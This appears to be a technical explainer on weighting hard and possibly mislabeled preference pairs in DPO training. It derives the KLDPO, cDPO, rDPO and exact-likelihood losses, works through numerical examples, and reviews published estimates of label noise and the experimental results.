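# Hard preference pairs and mislabeled preference pairs in direct preference optimization: when to raise their weight and when to lower it

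## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and the pairs a model fits worst

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as preferred (the chosen response) and the other as rejected. The labels come from paid annotators, users, or another language model acting as a judge. Developers usually apply DPO after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Comparisons are useful because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

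A hard pair is one with a high loss, whatever the cause, either under the model being trained or under a separate model that was not trained on the pair. Some methods raise the weight of hard pairs, on the assumption that the model has not yet learned something it should. Others lower it, on the assumption that the labels are probably wrong. Both kinds of method are called "robust".

### From comparisons to a loss

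The standard statistical model of a comparison is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response y to a prompt x a numerical reward r(x, y), and the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If they differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance.

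Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older approach, fits a separate reward model to the comparisons. It then trains the language model to earn high rewards while a penalty keeps it close to a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The penalized problem has an exact solution, in which the best model π multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

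r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The first part is the implicit reward. It is positive when training has made a response more probable than it was under the reference model. The second part is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the margin:

m = β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

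Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(m) is the probability that the language model implicitly gives to the label, and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, −log σ(m). A negative margin m means the language model ranks the rejected response above the chosen one.

### How plain DPO weights its pairs

Training moves the model's parameters along the gradient of the loss. Written out, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its derivative with respect to the margin is −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)), which equals −σ(−m). By the chain rule, each pair therefore pushes its own margin upward with a force proportional to

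s = σ(−m)

A pair's gradient weight equals one minus the probability that the model gives to the label, so it rises and falls with the loss. The weight is near 0 for a pair the model ranks correctly and confidently, 0.5 for a pair with a margin of zero, and near 1 for a pair the model firmly ranks the wrong way. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important because the language model could degenerate when they removed it.

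Four pairs with margins of +3, +1, 0 and −2 show the size of the effect. The last column gives each pair's share of the total weight.

| Margin m | Probability of the label, σ(m) | Loss, −log σ(m) | Gradient weight, s | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3% |
| +1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 16% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 29% |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 52% |

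Of the four pairs, the one whose label the model contradicts supplies about 52% of the weight, almost 19 times as much as the pair at +3. This comparison does not account for how strongly a change in the parameters moves each margin, which varies from pair to pair. Plain DPO therefore already favors hard pairs before any other method reweights them, but only up to a limit. If the last margin fell from −2 to −10, the loss would rise from about 2 to about 10, but the weight would rise only from 0.88 to almost exactly 1.

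Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), who propose a noise-robust variant of DPO in *ROPO*, argue that giving more weight to pairs the model ranks against their labels is risky when a label is incorrect. The model's ranking may be the correct one, and DPO then pushes hardest in the wrong direction.

The loss also carries no information about a pair at the start of training. The trained model and the reference model are normally identical at the first step, so every margin is zero, every loss is 0.69 and every weight is 0.5. Losses begin to differ only when what the model learns from some pairs affects its margins on others. Even then, the difference in loss between correct and flipped labels can stay small for a long time. Liang and colleagues consider a case where 30% of labels are flipped at random and 60% of raters would prefer the better response. A model that fitted this data perfectly would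 give the better response a 54% probability of being preferred (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), so a correct label would have a probability of 54% and a flipped one 46%. If the model's estimates are off by more than 4 percentage points, the flipped label can have the lower loss. A method that sorts pairs by loss early in training may therefore sort them largely by chance.

### Four reasons for a high loss

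Suppose that training has gone far enough for the losses to be informative, and one pair stands at −2. The simplest explanation is a flipped label, which marks the worse response as the preferred one. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, looked for such labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of human comparisons released by Anthropic. In one of their examples, the user calls board games a great idea for a date and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" The chosen response talks about board games again, while the rejected one suggests other activities such as dancing and hiking. Yeh and colleagues count the label as a clear mistake, but a rater could fairly take the question as a request for more board games, so even a seemingly clear case of a flipped label can be arguable.

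An ambiguous pair is one on which competent raters would split nearly evenly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, distinguishes this from label noise because several outputs may be valid under different intentions. Pairs can also be ambiguous because both responses are bad. Yeh and colleagues found pairs in which both gave harmful or false advice, and annotators who had no "both are bad" option had to pick one more or less at random. In the Bradley-Terry model, the two rewards of an ambiguous pair are nearly equal, so the right margin is about zero and the average loss cannot fall much below 0.69. A margin of −2 arises when the model has learned a strong preference from other pairs, such as for longer answers, and the nearly random label goes against that preference.

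The label may also be correct but come from a kind of user or prompt that is rare in the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. If nine in ten raters prefer detail, the model learns to give detailed answers, and the tenth rater's pairs get negative margins. These hard pairs contain what the model has not learned, but it can learn this only if something in the prompt, such as its topic or phrasing, indicates which kind of user is asking. Without such a cue, a single model cannot satisfy both groups, and a minority label cannot be distinguished from a majority label that was flipped.

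Finally, a label may be correct for reasons the model is unable to recognize. For example, one of two long proofs might contain an error that an expert notices but the model cannot detect. Extra weight on that pair does not enable the model to check proofs. It may well teach the model to memorize the pair or rely on an irrelevant difference between the two texts.

The margin is −2 in all of these cases, even though they call for different treatment. The cases also overlap. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, point out that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, so the pairs that are hard for the model are also likely to be the ones people label badly. Terminology adds to the confusion, because Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, count both incorrect and ambiguous pairs as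 noise and model them all as true preferences reversed at random, with a fixed flip rate ε.

### How much of the data is mislabeled

Papers often put preference noise at 20% to 40%. Liang and colleagues cite seven earlier studies for that range, covering both human annotators and language models. Newer work reports a wider range of figures, largely because it measures several different things. Yeh and Li (2025) observe in *Clean First, Align Later* that no ground truth exists for whether a preference label is correct. One of the 13 data-cleaning methods they benchmark trains eight reward models on a dataset, averages their margins, and treats the pairs with the lowest margins as mislabeled. Yeh and Li try cutoffs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and report the one that works best, so the supposed error rate is a setting they tune.

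The most direct check is to ask the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which 10 participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of cases. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected by chance. If each person has a settled preference and misreports it with probability ε (the flip rate) on each occasion, the two answers match with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 68% then implies an ε of 20%, with about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. The sample is small, and the true rate of reversals is probably somewhat lower, because a move to "about the same" counts as a disagreement without being a reversal. Still, the gap between strong and slight preferences suggests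 that much of the apparent error comes from pairs that are close to ambiguous.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined self-consistency on a larger scale, using 100-point ratings instead of comparisons. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by participants from many countries, the same annotator gave near-identical items scores at least 15 points apart in 19.9% of 683 cases. One person rated the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes, meaning responses from people who have no real preference to report. For PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, the figure is higher, at 35.7%, but it includes prompts that differ in harmfulness, for which different scores may be correct. On the prompts they judged equivalent, 29.2% of the ratings differed by more than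 15 points.

In the same study, the less consistent PluriHarms annotators also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. Their errors lean in one direction, which is hard to reconcile with labels that flip at random, so a single number may not summarize the noise well.

Agreement between different people is easier to measure, but their disagreements can reflect either mistakes or real differences of opinion. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all of them agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. The team made the pairs difficult on purpose by discarding reports with evident factual errors and keeping only the two best for each query. Under the same simple assumption as before,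 71.4% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 17% for one expert and about 8% for a majority vote of three. Voting corrects many mistakes when a pair has a right answer, but on an ambiguous pair it only hides the disagreement.

*TaP* (2025), which describes an automated way to generate preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement among people on 300 sampled pairs and more than 90% among language models. The models' higher agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Telling an ambiguous pair from a mislabeled one takes many more labels per pair than most datasets contain. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) uses 25 human labels for each of 500 response pairs, compared with about three per item in typical datasets. Twenty-five labels are enough to show a near-even split, which looks the same as unanimity when a pair has only one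 label, as in much DPO training data.

Automated detection gives the most dramatic but least certain numbers. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that searches datasets for suspect labels, on five common preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF (another name for Anthropic-HH) and 47.8% in SHP. Nobody verified that the flagged labels were wrong. The analysis also treats each response separately, whereas the labels in HH-RLHF and SHP come from comparisons. In those two datasets, a good response is labeled as rejected if it was paired with a better one, so a program that evaluates it alone may flag the label. This probably explains part of the gap between datasets. The flags are best read as another measure of hardness, since they don't distinguish between its possible causes.

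Researchers can count the causes separately only by reading the pairs. Yeh and colleagues read the Anthropic-HH pairs on which their own annotators agreed least, and attributed 28% of the unreliability to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion. That leaves about 6% for all other causes, including plain mistakes. This 6% understates mistakes in the dataset as a whole, because when annotators all see that a label is wrong, they agree, and the pair isn't counted. Still, the result suggests that disagreement is a poor way to find flipped labels.

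### Two directions of reweighting

Training normally gives every pair equal weight. Distributionally robust optimization, a branch of optimization theory, addresses the risk that the training data may not match the conditions in which the model will be used. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method as training for the worst case among all data distributions within a set radius of the training data. These distributions form the ambiguity set, a name unrelated to ambiguous pairs. For a fixed collection of pairs, each distribution in the set divides the weight among the pairs differently, and the radius limits how unequal the weights can be.

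Worst-case reweighting trains on the member of the set that makes the loss largest. This raises the weight of hard pairs, because the loss grows when they count for more. KLDPO is a method of this kind. Optimistic reweighting trains on the member that makes the loss smallest, which lowers the weight of hard pairs. Dr. DPO, proposed by Wu and colleagues, works in this direction. Either change acts on top of the weighting already in the DPO gradient. In the four-pair example, worst-case reweighting raises the share of the pair at −2 above 52%, and optimistic reweighting lowers it below 52%.

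## KLDPO: training against the worst-case reweighting of the data

KLDPO addresses preference shift. Developers collect preferences once, from particular people, and the eventual users may want something different. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes that work has become stressful and asks for advice. Some people in that position want kind words, while others want practical steps, such as setting priorities or talking to a manager. If the raters mostly favor kind words, plain DPO produces a comforting model, which disappoints users who want practical help.

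KLDPO trains against the worst-case reweighting of the data, so it doesn't require knowing who those users will be or which group of people each training pair came from.

### Deriving the worst-case weights

Take n preference pairs with losses l₁, …, lₙ. Ordinary training gives each pair the weight qᵢ = 1/n. An imaginary adversary may replace these with other weights pᵢ that also sum to one, but the new weights must stay close to the old ones. KLDPO measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

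D(p, q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when all pairs have equal weight and reaches log n when one pair has all the weight. The ambiguity set, here called a KL ball, contains every weighting whose divergence is at most the radius ρ. The adversary chooses the weighting in the ball that maximizes the weighted loss Σ pᵢlᵢ.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to add each constraint to the objective with a multiplier, λ for the radius and μ for the requirement that the weights sum to one:

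Σ pᵢlᵢ + λ[ρ − Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)] + μ[1 − Σ pᵢ]

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every pᵢ is zero:

lᵢ − λ[log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + 1] − μ = 0

Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = qᵢ exp[(lᵢ − μ − λ)/λ]

Since λ, μ and qᵢ are the same for every pair, the weights differ only through the losses. With λ renamed τ, the temperature, the result is

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ/τ)

A pair therefore gets e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of a pair whose loss is lower by τ. A larger ball means a smaller τ and more unequal weights. In Dr. DPO, Wu and colleagues use the opposite sign in the exponent.

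The KL ball around a dataset contains only reweightings of the pairs already in it, because the divergence is infinite for anything else. KLDPO cannot supply a preference that no rater expressed, so it can help future users only if some of the existing pairs reflect what they want. Xu and colleagues set τ directly instead of choosing a radius. All losses start out equal, so the effective radius is zero at first and grows as the losses spread out. The range of future preferences the model trains for therefore depends on how training goes.

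### From the formula to an algorithm

Each training step in KLDPO starts by computing the ordinary DPO loss for each pair. The algorithm subtracts the average loss from each pair's loss, divides the result by τ, and takes the exponential to get the pair's weight. It then updates the model with the gradient of the weighted sum of the losses. This takes one gradient computation per step, while WDPO, a companion method in the same paper, takes two. WDPO instead measures the distance between datasets with the Wasserstein distance, and it penalizes losses that change sharply when the input changes slightly rather than reweighting pairs by their losses.

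Large models train on several processors, each of which handles only a few pairs at a time. Xu and colleagues average the losses across all the processors, because an average over a few pairs would make the weights noisy. But if the weights were scaled to sum to one, the average would cancel out and its noise would not matter. This suggests that in practice they use the weights without rescaling, in which case a batch with widely spread losses also produces a larger total gradient. The ratio between any two pairs' weights is the same either way.

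The paper also bounds the error in the model's parameters for a simplified class of models, in which the logarithm of a response's probability is a linear function of known features plus a constant for each prompt. The bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of preference pairs, compared with n^(−1/2) for plain DPO. Halving it therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four. The bound also contains the factor exp(L/λ), where L is the highest possible loss and λ is the lowest temperature allowed. L is at least 0.69, the loss at a margin of zero. At a temperature of 0.005, which Xu and colleagues use in their experiments, the factor exceeds 10⁶⁰, so the bound is too large to be useful in practice.

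### The four-pair example

Each pair's gradient weight under KLDPO is its worst-case probability p times its plain DPO weight s. The probability p depends on the model, but the gradient calculation can treat it as fixed because p already maximizes the weighted loss, so small changes in p have no first-order effect on that loss.

| Margin m | Share under plain DPO | Worst-case probability, τ = 1 | Share under KLDPO, τ = 1 | Share under KLDPO, τ = 0.1 |
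|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 3% | 8% | 1% | below 0.0001% |
| +1 | 16% | 11% | 4% | below 0.0001% |
| 0 | 29% | 16% | 11% | below 0.0001% |
| −2 | 52% | 66% | 84% | above 99.9999% |

At τ = 1, the share of the pair at −2 rises from 52% to 84%. At τ = 0.1, the other three pairs together have a share of about one in three million, so the model effectively trains on that pair alone. The KL divergence is 0.38 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1 it is almost log 4 ≈ 1.39, the largest value possible with four pairs.

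KLDPO also removes the upper limit on a badly fitted pair's influence. At τ = 1, exp(loss) equals 1 + e^(−m), and multiplying it by s gives e^(−m), which grows without bound as the margin falls. If the last pair's margin were −10 instead of −2, its share would rise from 52% to 55% under plain DPO, but from 84% to 99.99% under KLDPO.

### What the published temperatures imply

Xu and colleagues report results for temperatures between 0.005 and 0.1. Any of these would put almost all the weight on the pair with a margin of −2 in the four-pair example. Real batches may be less extreme because β scales every margin. The experiments with Meta's open-weight LLaMA models use β = 0.01, so the model would have to shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of e²⁰⁰ against the label to reach a margin of −2.

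Even a pair with a small shift can dominate a batch, though, if τ is small enough. Suppose that 127 of the 128 pairs in a batch have a margin of zero and one has a margin of −0.05. At β = 0.01, the log-odds of that pair's two responses have moved by 5 against the label, which is only 0.01 per token (a word or part of a word) over a 500-token response. The pair's loss is 0.025 higher than the others'. At τ = 0.1, it gets about 1% of the worst-case probability, hardly more than an equal share. It gets 9% at τ = 0.01 and 55% at τ = 0.005.

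The published algorithm puts no cap on the weights, and Xu and colleagues do not report how widely losses vary within a batch. In their GPT-2 experiment they limit the size of the total gradient, but this shrinks the update without changing each pair's share of it, so it is unclear whether their KLDPO models learned from most of the data or from a few pairs per batch. The same temperature τ also has a much stronger effect when β is larger, so τ values cannot be compared directly across experiments that use different β.

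### If the hardest pair has a flipped label

If the label on the pair at −2 is flipped, plain DPO pushes the model toward the worse response with a force of 0.88, while a correct label would have pushed it toward the better one with a force of 0.12. The two forces add to 1 at any margin. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use this fact to show that, in the same simplified class of models, flipping a label changes a pair's DPO gradient by a fixed amount, which a developer can calculate before training.

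KLDPO multiplies each pair's gradient by a weight that increases with its loss. In a batch of 128, one pair's weight can rise from 1/128 to nearly 1, which gives a flipped label up to 128 times its usual influence on that step. This influence shrinks as the model fits the wrong label and the loss falls. As τ approaches zero, however, KLDPO minimizes the largest loss in the dataset. If copies of the same pair have opposite labels, the largest of their losses is smallest when the margin is zero, so a single flipped copy can cancel any number of correct ones.

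If random flips affect 20% of labels and the model's probabilities are right, Bayes' rule gives a 65% chance that the label at −2 is flipped and a 1% chance that the label at +3 is. Worst-case reweighting would then move weight from labels that are almost certainly correct to one that is probably wrong. The argument for KLDPO therefore has to be that the model's probabilities are wrong, at least for the users the model will later serve.

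### Three experiments with shifted preferences

The test closest to the opening example uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Xu and colleagues trained one copy to score texts for five emotions, then used its anger and fear scores as rewards for a second copy that writes short texts. The training preferences gave fear a weight of 0.9 and anger 0.1, combining the two rewards as a sum in one version and as a geometric mean in another. The evaluation then shifted the weights gradually toward anger. In the results, which are reported only as curves, DPO did best near the training mixture and much worse as anger gained weight, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed stable and outperformed it under the shift.

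The training data did contain some information about anger. When the two emotions favor different texts, anger decides the comparison of summed scores if the gap in anger is more than nine times the gap in fear. Extra weight on these pairs would teach the model something that most pairs do not, which is a plausible source of the gain.

The next experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 objectives such as honesty and verbosity. LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion parameters, produced two responses to each prompt from HelpSteer2, a public dataset. The team labeled the responses by their average score on two objectives, and tried three combinations of objectives. They then evaluated the trained models on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five scores for every combination.

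KLDPO's gains were broader than expected from a theory of preference shift. For the combination of correctness and helpfulness, KLDPO also did better on those two objectives. Training for the worst case normally lowers performance on the training objective somewhat in return for better performance elsewhere. A gain on both suggests that KLDPO improved training more generally, or that plain DPO was poorly tuned. ArmoRM supplied both the labels and the evaluation, so the experiment covers only shifts among that model's own objectives.

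For the third experiment, LLaMA models of three sizes wrote ten responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt. The response that ArmoRM scored highest became the chosen one, and the response it scored lowest became the rejected one. Xu and colleagues then ran the trained models on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which has six tests: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (varied reasoning tasks), MATH, GPQA (difficult science questions), MUSR (reasoning over long stories) and MMLU (academic knowledge). The numbers are shares of the maximum score.

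| Model | Method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MUSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | DPO | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1B | KLDPO, τ = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 3B | DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 8B | DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
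| 8B | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

KLDPO's large gains over DPO are in instruction following and, for the two bigger models, in mathematics. It scores lower than DPO on MUSR at every model size. For the 8B model the drop is 8 to 10 points, mostly from questions about where characters believe objects to be and how to allocate people to teams. Across the leaderboard's 39 subtasks, the 8B model at τ = 0.01 scores higher than DPO on 22, lower on 13 and the same on 4. The 22 include all seven mathematics subtasks, with the algebra score rising from 0.04 to 0.44.

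Such a jump is hard to attribute to better preferences. The 8B model scores lower in mathematics after DPO than the 1B model does, which suggests that DPO damaged an ability the larger model already had. Its IFEval score also fell from 0.62 after two passes through the data to 0.53 after four. KLDPO may have done better partly because it changed the model less, or changed it in less harmful ways. Scores from before preference training would help to settle this, but the comparison doesn't include them, and it has no error bars. The leaderboard measures abilities, not the preferences of a new group of users, so it only indirectly tests whether KLDPO serves its purpose.

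None of the three experiments deliberately flips labels. In the leaderboard experiment, every label agrees with ArmoRM by construction, and pairing the best of ten responses with the worst makes close calls less likely. A hard pair in this data is therefore one that the model has not learned or cannot learn, unless ArmoRM ranked the pair wrongly.

It is less clear whether KLDPO coped with label noise in the emotion experiment, because the paper describes the labeling in two ways. The main text describes labels assigned by the Bradley-Terry model, which lets the lower-scoring response win some of the time. The emotion scores lie between 0 and 1, so if the team drew labels at random on that scale, the lower-scoring response would win at least 27% of the time. The appendix instead describes the mixed score as determining the chosen response, which would leave no label noise of this kind.

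### Moving a fixed share of the weight

The exponential weights come from the KL divergence, and a different measure of distance gives a different worst case. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new weights. A radius of ρ then lets the adversary move a share ρ of the total weight. The adversary does the most damage by moving it from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest.

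In the four-pair example with ρ = 0.2, the weight of the pair at +3 drops from 0.25 to 0.05, and the weight of the pair at −2 rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The other two pairs keep their weights. After multiplication by s, the pair at −2 has 67% of the gradient weight, compared with 52% under plain DPO and 84% under KLDPO at τ = 1. The amount of weight moved does not depend on the size of the losses, so a pair with an extremely bad fit gains no more weight than one with a moderately bad fit.

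Mandal and colleagues want a model that handles unfamiliar prompts. Their equation 5, which defines robust DPO, omits the minus sign in front of the logarithm, but equation 6 restores it. As written, equation 5 would train the model against its labels and concentrate on the pairs the model fits best.

They trained Google's small Gemma-2B-it model on 400,000 pairs and evaluated it on held-out data from the same source and on two other datasets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. Raising ρ from zero (plain DPO) to 0.8 improved the score on the original source from 60.9 to 64.4, on HHH-Alignment from 69.2 to 70.6, and on MT-Bench from 61.1 to 63.5. As with KLDPO on ArmoRM's objectives, the score improved on unshifted data as well as shifted data, and here it improved most on the original source. At ρ = 1, where the adversary can put all of a batch's weight on its worst pair, the score on the original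 source was still 64.5, but the score on HHH-Alignment fell to 64.5, below plain DPO's.

Separate reward models lost accuracy with much less reweighting. Mandal and colleagues trained them on the same data and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better response higher. Average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 72.9% at ρ = 0.2, then fell to 61.0% at ρ = 0.4 and 46.4% at ρ = 1.

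## Label smoothing and rDPO: correcting for an assumed rate of flipped labels

KLDPO treats every label as correct and puts extra weight on labels that disagree with the model's ranking. Other methods assume that some labels are wrong. The simplest use the same flip rate ε for every pair. A developer who knows ε still cannot tell which labels are wrong, but can correct for them on average. Three losses do this, and they treat hard pairs very differently.

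### Three losses for the same noise

Let L(m) = −log σ(m) be the plain DPO loss. Reversing a label changes the sign of the margin, so the loss for the reversed label is L(−m). Since σ(−m) = e^(−m) σ(m), the two losses differ by exactly the margin:

L(−m) = L(m) + m

The most direct approach is to calculate the probability of the label that appears in the data. Either the rater chose that label and nothing changed it, or the rater chose the opposite label and a flip reversed it. Adding the two probabilities and taking the negative logarithm gives the exact likelihood loss:

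L_exact(m) = −log[(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m)]

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) traces this likelihood to a 1988 paper on contaminated data by the statistician J. B. Copas.

Label smoothing averages the two losses instead of the two probabilities:

L_cDPO(m) = (1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m) = L(m) + εm

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues credit this version to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO. Mitchell called it conservative DPO (cDPO). By Jensen's inequality, the average of two logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so the cDPO loss is never smaller than the exact loss.

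Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose a third loss, robust DPO (rDPO), which on average equals the loss on the labels before any flips. Call it R. If a pair's original label has margin m, the data show margin m with probability 1 − ε and margin −m with probability ε. R must therefore satisfy

(1 − ε) R(m) + ε R(−m) = L(m)

and, for a pair whose original label has margin −m,

(1 − ε) R(−m) + ε R(m) = L(−m)

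Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes R(−m). The factor left in front of R(m) is (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε. Hence

R(m) = [(1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε) = L(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε)

Because R satisfies the first equation for every margin, this derivation also proves that the loss is unbiased. The derivation requires ε to be below ½, since labels that flip half the time carry no information.

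In simplified form, cDPO adds a penalty for large margins, while rDPO adds a bonus for them. The formulas look so similar that researchers sometimes confuse them. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the cDPO formula, with its plus sign, as the rDPO loss. *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) extends rDPO to a method that scores segments of a response. Its formula, as printed, does not reverse the label in the second term, so the correction cancels and leaves the uncorrected loss.

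### The cost of an unbiased loss

An unbiased loss equals the clean-label loss on average, but it can differ greatly from it for a single label. The rDPO losses for a label and its reverse differ by |m|/(1 − 2ε). Random flips therefore give the loss a standard deviation of |m| √(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.375|m| at ε = 0.1 and 2.4|m| at ε = 0.4.

The same factor appears in the error bound that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove. For the simplified class of models used in the theory of KLDPO, with d parameters and n preference pairs, and with data that cover the features well, the error in the parameters is at most of the order

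[1/(1 − 2ε)] √(d/n)

As the number of pairs grows, rDPO's error shrinks at the same rate as plain DPO's does on clean labels. But to match plain DPO's bound, rDPO needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, or about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. For neural networks, the bound also has a term that does not vanish as the dataset grows.

The proof also assumes that the parameters are bounded, which matters because the rDPO loss has no lower bound. A model large enough to memorize its training labels can keep reducing the loss by increasing the margins, including those of flipped labels. Memorization also lowers the plain DPO loss, but the gradient shrinks toward zero as the margin grows. Under cDPO, the best margin for a memorized label is the finite value log((1 − ε)/ε), or about 2.2 when ε is 0.1.

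### What happens to the hardest pair

Differentiating the simplified losses gives the gradient weights. They are s − ε for cDPO and s + ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO, where s = σ(−m) is the weight under plain DPO. For the exact likelihood, the weight is

s × (1 − 2ε) σ(m) / [(1 − 2ε) σ(m) + ε]

The table applies these formulas to the four-pair example with ε = 0.1. The percentages are shares of the total weight, ignoring minus signs.

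| Margin m | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.05 (3%) | −0.05 (4%) | 0.17 (8%) | 0.04 (4%) |
| +1 | 0.27 (16%) | 0.17 (12%) | 0.39 (18%) | 0.23 (21%) |
| 0 | 0.50 (29%) | 0.40 (29%) | 0.63 (28%) | 0.40 (36%) |
| −2 | 0.88 (52%) | 0.78 (56%) | 1.01 (46%) | 0.43 (39%) |

Although cDPO is meant for noisy labels, it increases the share of the weight that goes to the pair with the most suspect label. It subtracts 0.1 from every pair's weight, which reduces the weights of easy pairs proportionally more than those of hard ones. Once a margin exceeds 2.2, the weight becomes negative and training pushes the margin back down, as it does for the pair at +3. This limits the model's confidence but does not single out labels that the model contradicts.

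rDPO adds 0.125 to every weight. This flattens the ratios between pairs, and no pair can have more than (1 − ε)/ε times the weight of another, which is 9 times at ε = 0.1 and 1.5 times at ε = 0.4. The share of the pair at −2 falls to 46%, but its weight rises from 0.88 to 1.01. If its label is flipped, rDPO pushes harder toward the worse response than plain DPO does. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that its updates are "more aggressive in the wrong direction" on such pairs. They rely on the correct labels, which are in the majority, to outweigh the flipped ones.

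That argument holds on average. Suppose a pair's original label has weight s. Under plain DPO, the label in the data pushes the margin up by s with probability 1 − ε and down by 1 − s with probability ε, for an average push of s − ε. cDPO would give the same push on clean labels, so random flips already smooth the labels. cDPO smooths them a second time, which lowers the average push to s − 2ε(1 − ε). rDPO restores it to exactly s.

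Only the exact likelihood discounts labels that the model's ranking contradicts. Flipping a label with probability ε is equivalent to replacing it with the result of a fair coin toss with probability 2ε, since half the tosses leave the label as it was. The fraction in the weight formula is the posterior probability that no coin toss replaced the label. At ε = 0.1, this probability is 80% before accounting for the model's ranking. It rises to 88% for the pair at +3 and falls to 49% for the pair at −2.

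As m goes to −∞, σ(m) goes to zero, and so does the weight. If the last pair's margin were −10, its share would be about 0.05% under the exact likelihood, compared with 55% under plain DPO, 59% under cDPO and 49% under rDPO. However, the weight is highest at m = −½ log((1 − ε)/ε), which is −1.1 for ε = 0.1, so moderately contradicted labels still have the most influence.

This protection depends on the model's ranking, so a correct label from a rare kind of user loses weight just as a flipped one does. The more firmly the model ranks such a pair the wrong way, the less the pair corrects the model. At the start of training, when all margins are zero, the exact likelihood cannot discount any pair.

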